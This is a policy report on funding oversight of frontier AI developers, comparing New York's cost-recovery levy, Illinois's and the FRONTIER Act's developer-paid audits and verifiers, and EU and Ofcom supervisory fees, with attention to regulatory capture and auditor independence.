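# Who pays for AI oversight: industry levies, audits bought by developers, and the alternatives

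## How oversight is paid for and where a payer can gain influence

AI oversight means checking whether the companies that build the most capable AI models follow the safety rules that apply to them. Laws differ in how they fund this work. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York will charge the largest developers for the public office that supervises them, starting on January 1, 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the same companies must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Illinois was the first state to require such an audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

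Both laws put these duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois will also charge these developers for its agency's costs, so they will pay both the agency and an auditor, but can choose only the auditor.

### The routes

An *appropriation* is money that a legislature grants a public body, usually each year. Developers contribute to it only as taxpayers.

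A *fee for service* is a charge for a particular piece of work, such as reviewing one application. Firms pay only when they apply, so the overseer's income rises and falls with the number of applications.

A *levy* is a compulsory charge on a whole class of firms, which each firm owes whether or not it receives any particular service. New York's charge is a levy. Somebody has to choose the *fee base*, which is the quantity used to split the bill, such as revenue, market value or spending on computing. Each firm's part of the bill is its *pro rata share*. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US regulator of savings banks, was funded this way. In 2004 its website listed assessments and fees on the institutions it regulated as the source of its funds. According to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, it charged them twice a year, based on the size, condition and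 complexity of each institution's portfolio.

In a *client-paid audit*, the audited company chooses and pays an outside firm. Listed companies' accounts are audited this way, as are makers of children's products and sellers of organic food in the United States. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 American audit systems and classes ten of them as third-party audits. In six of those ten, the audited firm selects and pays the auditor. In the other four, which include nursing home inspections, a regulator selects and pays the auditors, who are public staff.

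None of the 13 has one party choose the auditor and another pay. *Central appointment* separates these roles by having a third party, such as a regulator, pick the auditor and pass on the audited company's money.

An *industry-funded body* collects money from many firms and either assesses them itself or hires others to do it. If it also makes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision, it is a *self-regulatory organisation*. Unlike a levy-funded regulator, a self-regulatory organisation is privately run, and its members may sit on its board.

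*Donations* come from people or organisations with no duty to give. New York will use them alongside its levy. The state's governor has launched a center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state office review developers' safety frameworks, which set out how companies manage catastrophic risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the center is backed by $55 million in "donations and capital", without separating the two.

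### Five powers that can come with payment

Paying for oversight can bring five different powers, but a law can give each to a different party. So knowing that a developer pays for its oversight is not enough to know what it can decide by paying.

The most obvious way for a payer to gain influence is to choose the overseer. In studies that Raji and colleagues review, for example, car owners who could choose who inspected their car tended to choose a lenient inspector.

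A client can also influence an audit through the fee. The fee limits how many hours and how much expertise the auditor can put into the job, and a client can reward a favourable report by paying more for it. The Illinois General Assembly banned any payment that depends on the audit's results, but a developer and its auditor may still agree on a small fee for a shallow audit, provided the audit meets professional standards.

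Scope means the questions the overseer asks and the material it sees. Pymetrics, which sells AI hiring tools, helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". HireVue, another vendor of such tools, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope, handled public communication of the results and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read them. Raji and colleagues count both audits as compromised. When a company influences the scope in these ways, an auditor could answer every question honestly and still miss a serious fault.

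Renewal, the decision to use the same overseer again, can influence an auditor long before the contract ends, because an auditor who expects to lose a client over a strict report has a reason to soften it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and many observers think the firm's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

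Whoever controls an overseer's total budget can weaken oversight without interfering in any inspection. New York's state budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, according to a Ukrainian news report, Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The Act has the state recover the costs of administering it from developers, but gives them no vote on the size of those costs.

The table shows who usually holds each power. The "price" is what one developer pays.

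| Route | Chooses the overseer | Sets the price | Sets the scope | Decides on renewal | Sets the total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Legislature | No charge to the developer | Legislature and agency | Legislature | Legislature |
| Fee for service | Legislature | Legislature or agency | Legislature and agency | Legislature | Legislature or agency, within what applications bring in |
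| Levy | Legislature | Agency, by formula | Legislature and agency | Legislature | Legislature or agency |
| Client-paid audit | Developer | Developer and auditor | Developer, unless a law fixes it | Developer | Developers, contract by contract |
| Central appointment | Third party | Third party | Third party or legislature | Third party | Third party or legislature |
| Industry-funded body | The body's board | The body's board | The board, under any supervising agency | The board | The board, within what members will pay |
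| Donation | Donor | No charge to the developer | Donor and recipient | Donor | Donor |

Legislators can change the arrangements in any of these rows. In Illinois the developer will choose the auditor, negotiate the price and decide whether to rehire the firm the next year, but the Act lists what the audit report must contain and entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Without such provisions, the audited company may control nearly every part of the audit. Raji and colleagues argue that if a company selects and pays its auditor, determines the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may in practice be no different from the company auditing itself.

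The developer does not appear in the levy row, but that row describes only formal powers, and a payer can influence a regulator without them. Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank under the Office of Thrift Supervision, paid the office at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, which was 12 to 15% of the office's revenue. When the bank collapsed in 2008, JPMorgan Chase bought it and said it would not keep the savings-bank charter that had put Washington Mutual under the office's supervision. American Banker's *Wamu Vanishes, So May OTS and the Thrift Charter* quoted a former official of the office who could not see how anyone could avoid questioning its viability. A regulator that gets so much of its income from one firm has reason to care whether that firm stays, even if the firm never mentions the fees. The risk is greater when there are few payers, and few companies meet the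 definition of a large frontier developer.

### Regulatory capture

Political scientists and economists use the term *regulatory capture* for cases where a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The term properly applies to public bodies. The corresponding worry for a private auditor is a conflict of interest, which can do much the same harm to the public.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the demanding version of the definition, under which capture occurs when regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's, because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A rule that happens to suit an industry is therefore not evidence of capture by itself. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away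 from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Most allegations, including some famous ones, do not meet that standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more inclined it would be to take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission early on. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome made a prediction.

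*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on the regulation of new technology, uses a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is any process through which special interests affect state intervention. That definition would include much ordinary lobbying. The special interest also doesn't have to be the regulated industry. Carpenter and Moss accept that unions and activist groups can sway a regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related point about a future AI regulator and adds that capture need not involve corruption.

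Scholars also disagree about how complete capture tends to be. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit, which makes capture close to inevitable. Carpenter and Moss think capture comes in degrees. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy. Under *weak* capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be without any. A regulator whose income gives industry some influence may therefore still be worth having, and the sensible response may be to change how it collects its money.

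A firm can influence its regulator in several ways. This section has so far described financial influence, which arises when the overseer's budget or an auditor's next contract depends on the firm under review.

Payers can also gain influence through the information they hold. A regulator that knows less than the firms it oversees has to rely on what they choose to tell it. *Law Proofing the Future* names rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and finds all three in AI. There are already signs of this dependence. According to Raji and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical devices that use AI, and those benchmarks rest on limited, retrospective data.

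Hiring between regulators and industry is a third channel of influence. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, and an agency that recruits from the industry may adopt its outlook along with its expertise. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice-president of a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in such cases but stress that this is far from proof.

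Changing who pays for oversight directly affects only the influence that comes through money. A regulator funded entirely by appropriations can still depend on developers for information and lose its best staff to them. Funding does affect these other channels of influence indirectly, because a regulator with a large enough budget can hire its own experts and pay them well enough to stay.

### Independence and adequacy

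*Independence* is an overseer's freedom to reach findings the payer will dislike and to act on them. *Adequacy* means having enough money for the staff, skills and equipment the job requires. A funding route can provide one without the other.

The New York office that will run the RAISE Act could end up lacking either expertise or independence. Its first full-time hire was the deputy director for the Act, whose appointment the governor announced in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from the state's financial regulator were already helping, and more recruits were due within months. An office that small might owe the developers nothing but be unable to tell whether a company does what its safety framework says. If the developers' money paid for a full staff, the office could have the skills it needs but hesitate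 to anger one of the few companies that fund it.

Something close to the second situation happened at the Office of Thrift Supervision. Between 2004 and 2008, its examiners repeatedly found serious problems in Washington Mutual's lending, risk management and property appraisals. The bank promised to make the corrections they asked for but did not. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that the office did not use its enforcement powers to secure those corrections until the bank began losing billions of dollars.

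It is uncertain how far the fees explain this. The Senate report partly blames the office's habit of deferring to the managers of the banks it supervised, and says only that conflicts of interest "may have" weakened its will to act. An earlier opinion piece in American Banker noted that the office had lost money every year since 1998, as the number of savings banks fell by more than half, and argued that Washington Mutual had become too big for it to regulate.

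## The case for a levy that funds a public regulator

A levy makes the companies that create a risk pay for controlling it. If New York funded its AI office from general taxes, residents who never use a frontier model would help pay to oversee companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Under a levy, oversight becomes a cost of building these models, like chips and electricity, and developers can pass it on to their customers.

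A levy can also bring in more money as the industry grows, which matters because overseeing AI developers takes permanent staff, who need salaries even in years when tax revenue falls. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that these companies need supervisors, meaning public officials with powers to gather information and a good deal of discretion. The article treats supervision as a last resort, for cases where no other form of regulation can do the job and the stakes justify giving officials that discretion, and it concludes that frontier AI is such a case.

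Perhaps the best argument for a levy is that a developer cannot dismiss a regulator the way it can dismiss an auditor. The developer has to keep paying the regulator for as long as it does business in the jurisdiction, however harsh the last inspection was.

New York has put its AI office inside a regulator already funded by industry, the State Department of Financial Services. The department told legislators in 2025 that charges on the firms it regulates cover all its costs. The fines it imposes go to the state's General Fund. A regulator funded this way can grow. *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026) reports that the department's team supervising virtual currency companies tripled in size and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions while Kaitlin Asrow, later the department's acting head, ran it.

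Asrow was describing her own record to the people who vote on her budget, but the law firm Jones Walker also credits the department with aggressive enforcement of its cybersecurity rules, and expects AI developers to face similar scrutiny. So levy funding doesn't always make a regulator timid. But the department has an advantage that an AI regulator lacks, because it supervises more than 3,000 financial institutions and can anger any one of them without risking much of its funding.

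### What New York will charge

Section 1428 of the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes the charge on AI developers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years.

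Developers will each pay a pro rata share of "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the Act. Direct costs would normally include the salaries of officials who review safety frameworks, and indirect costs a portion of the rent, computer systems and legal staff that those officials share with the rest of the department.

Because the levy is calculated from costs, it can rise when the state takes on more work. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would let regulators look more closely at how companies develop models and require independent audits. If legislators added those duties to the same article of state law, developers would pay for the officials who carry them out.

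The Act is less clear about a developer that refuses to pay. After a hearing, the office may charge it "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could be on top of the original debt, which would double the bill, or it could be only the debt itself, in which case a developer would lose little by waiting. The Act's penalty of $1,000 a day is for missing or false disclosure statements, and even if it applied to non-payment, it would come to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the charge covers. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but non-payment is not among the violations that carry those fines.

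That leaves the ban on operating as the most serious sanction. It would be severe, but the Act does not set out a procedure for shutting down a model. The Paypers reported that when New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

Developers also don't know how the state will divide the cost among them. The Act does not name a fee base, so the department could divide it equally or by revenue, computing power or number of models. In late November 2026, with registration due by January 1, the National Law Review published a compliance guide that told developers "assessment payments also require attention" but gave no amount or formula.

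### The new office's budget and staff

The AI office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The governor asked for $21.2 million for its first year in the 2026–27 budget, and the legislature approved $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026). Developers will repay the cost of administering the Act, but legislators still decide how much the office can spend.

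Federal regulators work under similar arrangements. Each year the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, must set fees that it can reasonably expect to cover the budget Congress has given it. This keeps elected politicians in charge of the regulator's size. It also weakens the claim that a levy grows with the industry, because the money grows only if legislators let the regulator spend more.

DIGIT's budget may also have to cover work that AI developers don't pay for. Asrow described it as a central body for digital safety and technology governance, which is a wider job than administering the RAISE Act. The department can charge developers only for the costs of the Act, so it will have to decide how much of the office's spending counts as one of those costs.

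Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the Act, is a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman's office will receive reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments every quarter. From 2028 it must publish an annual report. The state's technology and homeland security agencies are helping to set up the system, WRFA reports.

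The state has not announced how large the office will eventually be, and the $10.4 million has to pay for computer systems as well as people, according to Finance.ua. If we assume a specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits, the entire sum would pay for about 40 people. A team of that size might be able to read every document the developers file, but it would find it much harder to test their models independently, since the same money would have to cover the computing.

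### Charter fees

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed charging AI companies for federal permission to operate. Under her National AI Charter Act, released in October 2026, AI companies would need a public charter, which would have to be reapproved every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Charter fees would fund a new National AI Charter Authority, which would approve smaller companies, oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is still a framework and that nobody has introduced it as a bill.

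Whether the fees could support a regulator would depend heavily on when companies paid them. If companies paid only on approval, each would pay once a decade, while the authority would need inspectors every year. An annual charge for holding a charter would effectively be a levy. Jayapal modelled the system on national banks, which pay their federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, twice a year according to their assets.

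Banking also shows the danger of letting companies choose between charters. JPMorgan Chase already had a different kind of charter when it dropped Washington Mutual's. A single federal charter that every AI company needed would remove that choice. But the framework does not yet define "AI company", so no one can tell how many companies would pay.

### The European Union's supervisory fee

The European Union has been charging large internet companies for their own supervision since 2023. Its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of supervising platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 43 of the law makes these companies pay an annual fee, which the Commission calculates in four steps:

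1. It estimates what supervision will cost.
2. It works out the average number of monthly users that each service has in the EU.
3. It divides the cost among the services in proportion to their users.
4. It adds up the fees for all of a company's services and reduces the total if it exceeds 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous financial year.

If supervision costs €50 million and a company's services have 30% of all the users counted, its fee would be €15 million. If its net income was €20 billion, the cap would reduce the fee to €10 million. If it made a loss, it would pay nothing, however many users it had.

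Meta objected to that last feature, complaining that some companies with large user bases were paying nothing and leaving others with a disproportionate share of the total. Meta's own fee for the first year was about €11 million, out of roughly €45 million for all companies.

Meta and TikTok both sued the Commission, and on September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees for 2023. Article 43 requires the Commission to set out its method for calculating fees in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The Commission had instead put its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. The court held that this method belonged in the delegated act because the user count was an essential part of the calculation.

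The companies did not get their money back immediately, because the court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the procedure. The Commission called the correction purely formal and said it would adopt a delegated act and then issue new fee decisions.

The dispute doesn't seem to have made the Commission more cautious. Six weeks after the judgments, it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act's transparency rules. But the Commission is large and could survive without these fees, so a small AI regulator might behave differently in the same position.

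Meta and TikTok won without having to show that the Commission had overcharged them or that the fee was wrong in principle. New York's courts apply different law, but the state could face a similar argument because it has promised pro rata shares without defining them. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT adopt regulations, so the office could set the formula in a published rule before it sends any bills.

### Ofcom's online safety fees

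Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, charges for similar work but bases the fee on revenue. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a company is subject to the fee if its qualifying worldwide revenue is at least £250 million, unless its UK revenue is below £10 million. The first charging year began in April 2026.

"Qualifying" revenue is what a company earns worldwide from the parts of its services that the Act regulates, such as those where users see each other's posts. A company that sells phones and runs a social network would count only the revenue connected to the social network. As in New York and the EU, the charges are meant to recover the regulator's costs, so a larger fee base lowers the percentage each company pays without giving Ofcom more to spend.

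The British system avoids the problem Meta complained about, because companies with high revenue have to pay even if they make a loss. That would matter in AI, where a developer can take in billions of dollars and spend even more training its next model. Under the EU's cap, such a company would owe nothing while it was building its most powerful system.

Ofcom's method does require more accounting, because someone has to decide how much of a company's revenue comes from the regulated parts of its business. The company holds the records and has a reason to choose a low figure. The EU's user count also depends on a disputed measurement, so regulators can't simply look up the fee base under either system.

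### When only a few companies pay

Only a few companies would pay an AI levy, and how much influence that gives each of them depends on the levy's design. A *fixed-rate levy* charges each company a set percentage of something, such as its spending, and the regulator's income is the total collected. A *cost-recovery levy* divides an approved budget among the companies. New York, the EU, Ofcom and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission all use cost recovery.

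Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reported the capital spending that four large technology companies planned for 2026. Those plans total about $740 billion, using the upper figure where a company gave a range. A 0.05% levy on that spending, a rate borrowed from a proposal for a pooled industry fund, would raise about $370 million, more than 35 times DIGIT's budget.

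| Company | Planned spending | Equal share | Share by spending | Part of total, by spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $92.5 million | $110 million | 30% |
| Alphabet | $205 billion | $92.5 million | $102.5 million | 28% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $92.5 million | $85 million | 23% |
| Meta | $145 billion | $92.5 million | $72.5 million | 20% |

Either way, each of the four would provide a larger share of the regulator's income than Washington Mutual did at the Office of Thrift Supervision, where it provided 12 to 15%.

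If Amazon left a fixed-rate scheme, the regulator would lose $110 million a year. Under a cost-recovery scheme with the same budget, the regulator would lose nothing, because the other three companies' bills would rise by about 42% to cover Amazon's share. Those companies would have a good reason to want Amazon brought back in.

A fixed rate on spending also gives the regulator a financial interest in the industry's growth. If it ordered a pause that halved the four companies' spending, it would cut its own income by $185 million. A regulator that recovers its approved costs would get the same budget whether companies trained more models or fewer. I think this is a decisive reason to prefer cost recovery for an agency that may have to stop a company from training a model.

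Cost recovery also leaves companies with a reason to lobby for a smaller budget. If the four companies paid in proportion to their spending, Amazon would save about 30 cents for every dollar that legislators cut. If 3,000 financial institutions split the bill equally, each would save about a thirtieth of a cent, so none would have much reason to campaign for the cut. AI companies would also find it easier to organise.

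They could also try to get rid of the law that imposes the levy. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and a White House official criticised "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" when New York announced Gilman's appointment, Spangler reports. If a court struck down the RAISE Act, or Congress overrode it, the levy would end too.

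New York has some protection against pressure from individual payers. DIGIT's $10.4 million is about 2% of the roughly $506 million that the budget gives the Department of Financial Services for its operations, so the department would survive if a large developer left. Leaving would also be expensive, because the Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York. A developer would have to give up its customers in the state, not just move its headquarters.

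The small number of payers is a weaker objection to a levy like New York's than to the one that funded the Office of Thrift Supervision, because a bank could avoid that levy by changing its charter. Companies have their best chance to weaken oversight when the legislature sets the regulator's budget.

### Choosing the fee base

The worked example used capital spending because companies publish it, but it would be a poor basis for a real levy. The levy would fall on whoever builds the data centre, which is often not the company that trains the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Paypers names among the developers that must register in New York, have rented much of their computing from cloud companies. Rent is not capital spending, so a developer that rented all its computing would owe nothing.

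Cloud companies might raise their prices to recover the levy, which would pass some of the cost to developers, but also to hospitals, shops and everyone else who rents the same computers for ordinary work. Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses, which have nothing to do with the risks of frontier AI.

A levy could instead be based on how much computing each developer uses for training, on owned or rented machines. This would fit the RAISE Act, which already uses training operations to decide which models it covers. But a company that found a more efficient way to train would pay less for a model that might be just as dangerous. The regulator would also need access to technical records to check the figures.

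A levy based on revenue would cover developers that rent, and the RAISE Act already uses revenue to decide who counts as a large frontier developer. However, its revenue figure includes all of a company's affiliates. Suppose New York has only two payers. One is a conglomerate with $700 billion in revenue, $10 billion of it from AI models. The other is an AI company with $20 billion in revenue, all of it from AI. If they split $10.4 million by total revenue, the conglomerate pays about $10.1 million and the AI company about $300,000, although the AI company sells twice as much AI.

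If the levy counts only AI revenue, the result reverses, and the conglomerate pays about $3.5 million and the AI company $6.9 million. That seems closer to the principle that whoever creates the risk should pay. But it brings back a harder version of Ofcom's accounting problem. A company that builds a model into its search engine may never charge for the model separately, so any figure for the model's revenue would be an estimate.

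A levy based on AI revenue can also come too late. A developer may run its most dangerous experiments before it has a product to sell, and a model doesn't take less work to supervise because it has few customers. New York could address this by charging every large frontier developer the same minimum amount and dividing the rest in proportion to AI revenue. A company with little AI revenue would then still contribute, provided its group's total revenue was above $500 million. A start-up below that line would pay nothing under the present Act, even if it had trained a frontier model.

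## The case for audits that developers buy

A law that makes developers hire their own auditors does not need a fee base. Each company pays for its own audit, so nobody has to calculate how much of a conglomerate's revenue comes from AI. Legislators also don't have to approve the total, whereas New York's legislature decided DIGIT's funding and gave it about half of what the governor had asked for.

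An audit firm can therefore pay what it takes to hire good engineers and add the cost to its bill. If five developers each paid $10 million a year for an audit, the auditors would have $50 million, nearly five times DIGIT's budget. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would be spending 0.05% of it on the audit. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects such a market to attract engineers who used to work for the big AI companies, along with people from insurance and government AI safety institutes.

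Private firms may also be ready sooner. A new public office has to create and fill posts before it can inspect anyone, and DIGIT announced its first full-time hire less than four months before its law takes effect. Firms that already audit cybersecurity or algorithms have staff and methods, although they would have to learn about frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers should consider such firms for the audits Illinois will require.

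Audits have unusually broad political support too. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which considers voluntary measures too weak, wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named third-party auditing as an idea that already appeals to both large developers and safety advocates. A sceptic would reply that developers naturally prefer audits because they can choose the auditor.

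Supporters also argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. An audit is worth buying only if other people believe it, so a firm that approves a dangerous model may make its audits less valuable to all its other clients. But that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic developed the argument about competition in an April 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets". In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy services from one of these regulators, which compete to find the best methods. Officials must be able to recognise when a private regulator is failing, even if they don't know the best way to test a model.

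Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed a similar but voluntary system. A developer could seek certification from a government-authorised private body and, in return, be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection would give developers a reason to join without a legal duty, but it would also give them more to gain from a lenient certifier.

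The weak point in both proposals is the buyers' incentives. King argues that competition will reward good verifiers because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might avoid a strict verifier for much the same reasons. Unlike the buyer of a bad car, a developer that buys a bad safety audit is usually not the one who would suffer most from it.

Competition can therefore improve safety only if the government stops lenient verifiers from competing. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, wants the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice.

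### What Illinois will require

The Illinois audit rule is simpler than a regulatory market, because the state will not license the auditors. Annual audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

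The Illinois General Assembly banned payment that depends on an audit's results and barred auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. This stops an auditor from owning shares in its client, but the Act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether an auditor could also earn consulting fees from the developer, as Arthur Andersen did from Enron.

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the large platforms that pay the Commission's supervisory fee to also buy an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The Act also bans audit fees that depend on the result.

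An Illinois auditor will have to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies.

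Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The state's copy will have the same redactions, and officials who ask for access to the report also get a redacted version. Another clause keeps any unredacted report the state holds secret from the public, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. But the Act gives officials no clear right to an unredacted report, so they may have to judge an audit from a copy that the audited company has edited.

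The penalty for failing to have an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $1 million is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. Such a company could save money by skipping a thorough audit and paying the fine, though it would be publicly breaking the law.

The Illinois levy starts on January 1, 2027, a year before the audits. It covers what the state's emergency management agency expects to spend that year to administer the Act, plus any deficit from earlier years. Like New York's law, the Act does not name a fee base. The levy will pay for officials who keep a register of developers and review safety incident reports, while the auditor each company hires will inspect it more closely.

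Few firms may be able to do that work at first. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. A shortage would weaken the claim that firms will compete on quality. But it might help independence, because an auditor with other developers waiting can afford to lose a client.

### Auditors and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

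The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill, would combine an audit like Illinois's with a licensed market like Hadfield and Clark's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill would require two separate checks. Which ones a company needs would depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

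| Type of developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and a licensed verifier |

The compliance audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows the Illinois model. The developer chooses and pays an auditor, which checks whether the developer is following its own safety framework. The act also repeats the Illinois bans on financial interests and on payment that depends on results.

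The *independent verification organisation*, or verifier, has a harder job. It must judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would choose its verifier from those with a licence. The process would then run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time.
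2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will correct any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the government its own account, including the verifier's opinion.

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. Officials could also ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. A developer might still argue with its verifier over drafts, but it could not edit the finished report before the government saw it.

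A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan for its own tests and methods, which lets verifiers compete on method, and would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make.

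This gives a verifier a strong reason to report faults, which may be needed because the bill removes most of the threat of being sued. If a model causes a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since one disaster could bankrupt any firm that had approved the model. But under the bill, the main punishment for a verifier's careless work would be losing its licence.

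The bill's section on verifiers also has no rule about payment. The ban on results-based fees is in the section on compliance audits, so the Under Secretary might have to write a separate ban for verifiers. The bill calls for regulations on conflicts of interest and disclosure of income sources within 180 days of its enactment. Those regulations would also have to explain how a firm can be independent of the AI industry when most of its income comes from AI developers.

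Some developers could avoid hiring a verifier. King points out that a company that had spent well over $10 billion but had not yet earned any revenue would not count as very large, and he wants Congress to cover any company that passes either threshold. The duty to hire a verifier also begins only a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. If no suitable firm applied, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would at least reveal a shortage, because it would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence.

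### Who would pay for the licensing

Developers would pay the verifiers, but the government would still need money to supervise the verifiers' work. The Under Secretary's staff would have to judge applications, read each verifier's reports and decide disputes over redactions. They would supervise verifiers roughly as the PCAOB, the US body that inspects auditors, supervises accounting firms.

The FRONTIER Act charges large frontier developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes no levy, licence fee or appropriation for supervising verifiers, so the Commerce Department would probably have to pay for that supervision from the money Congress grants it each year.

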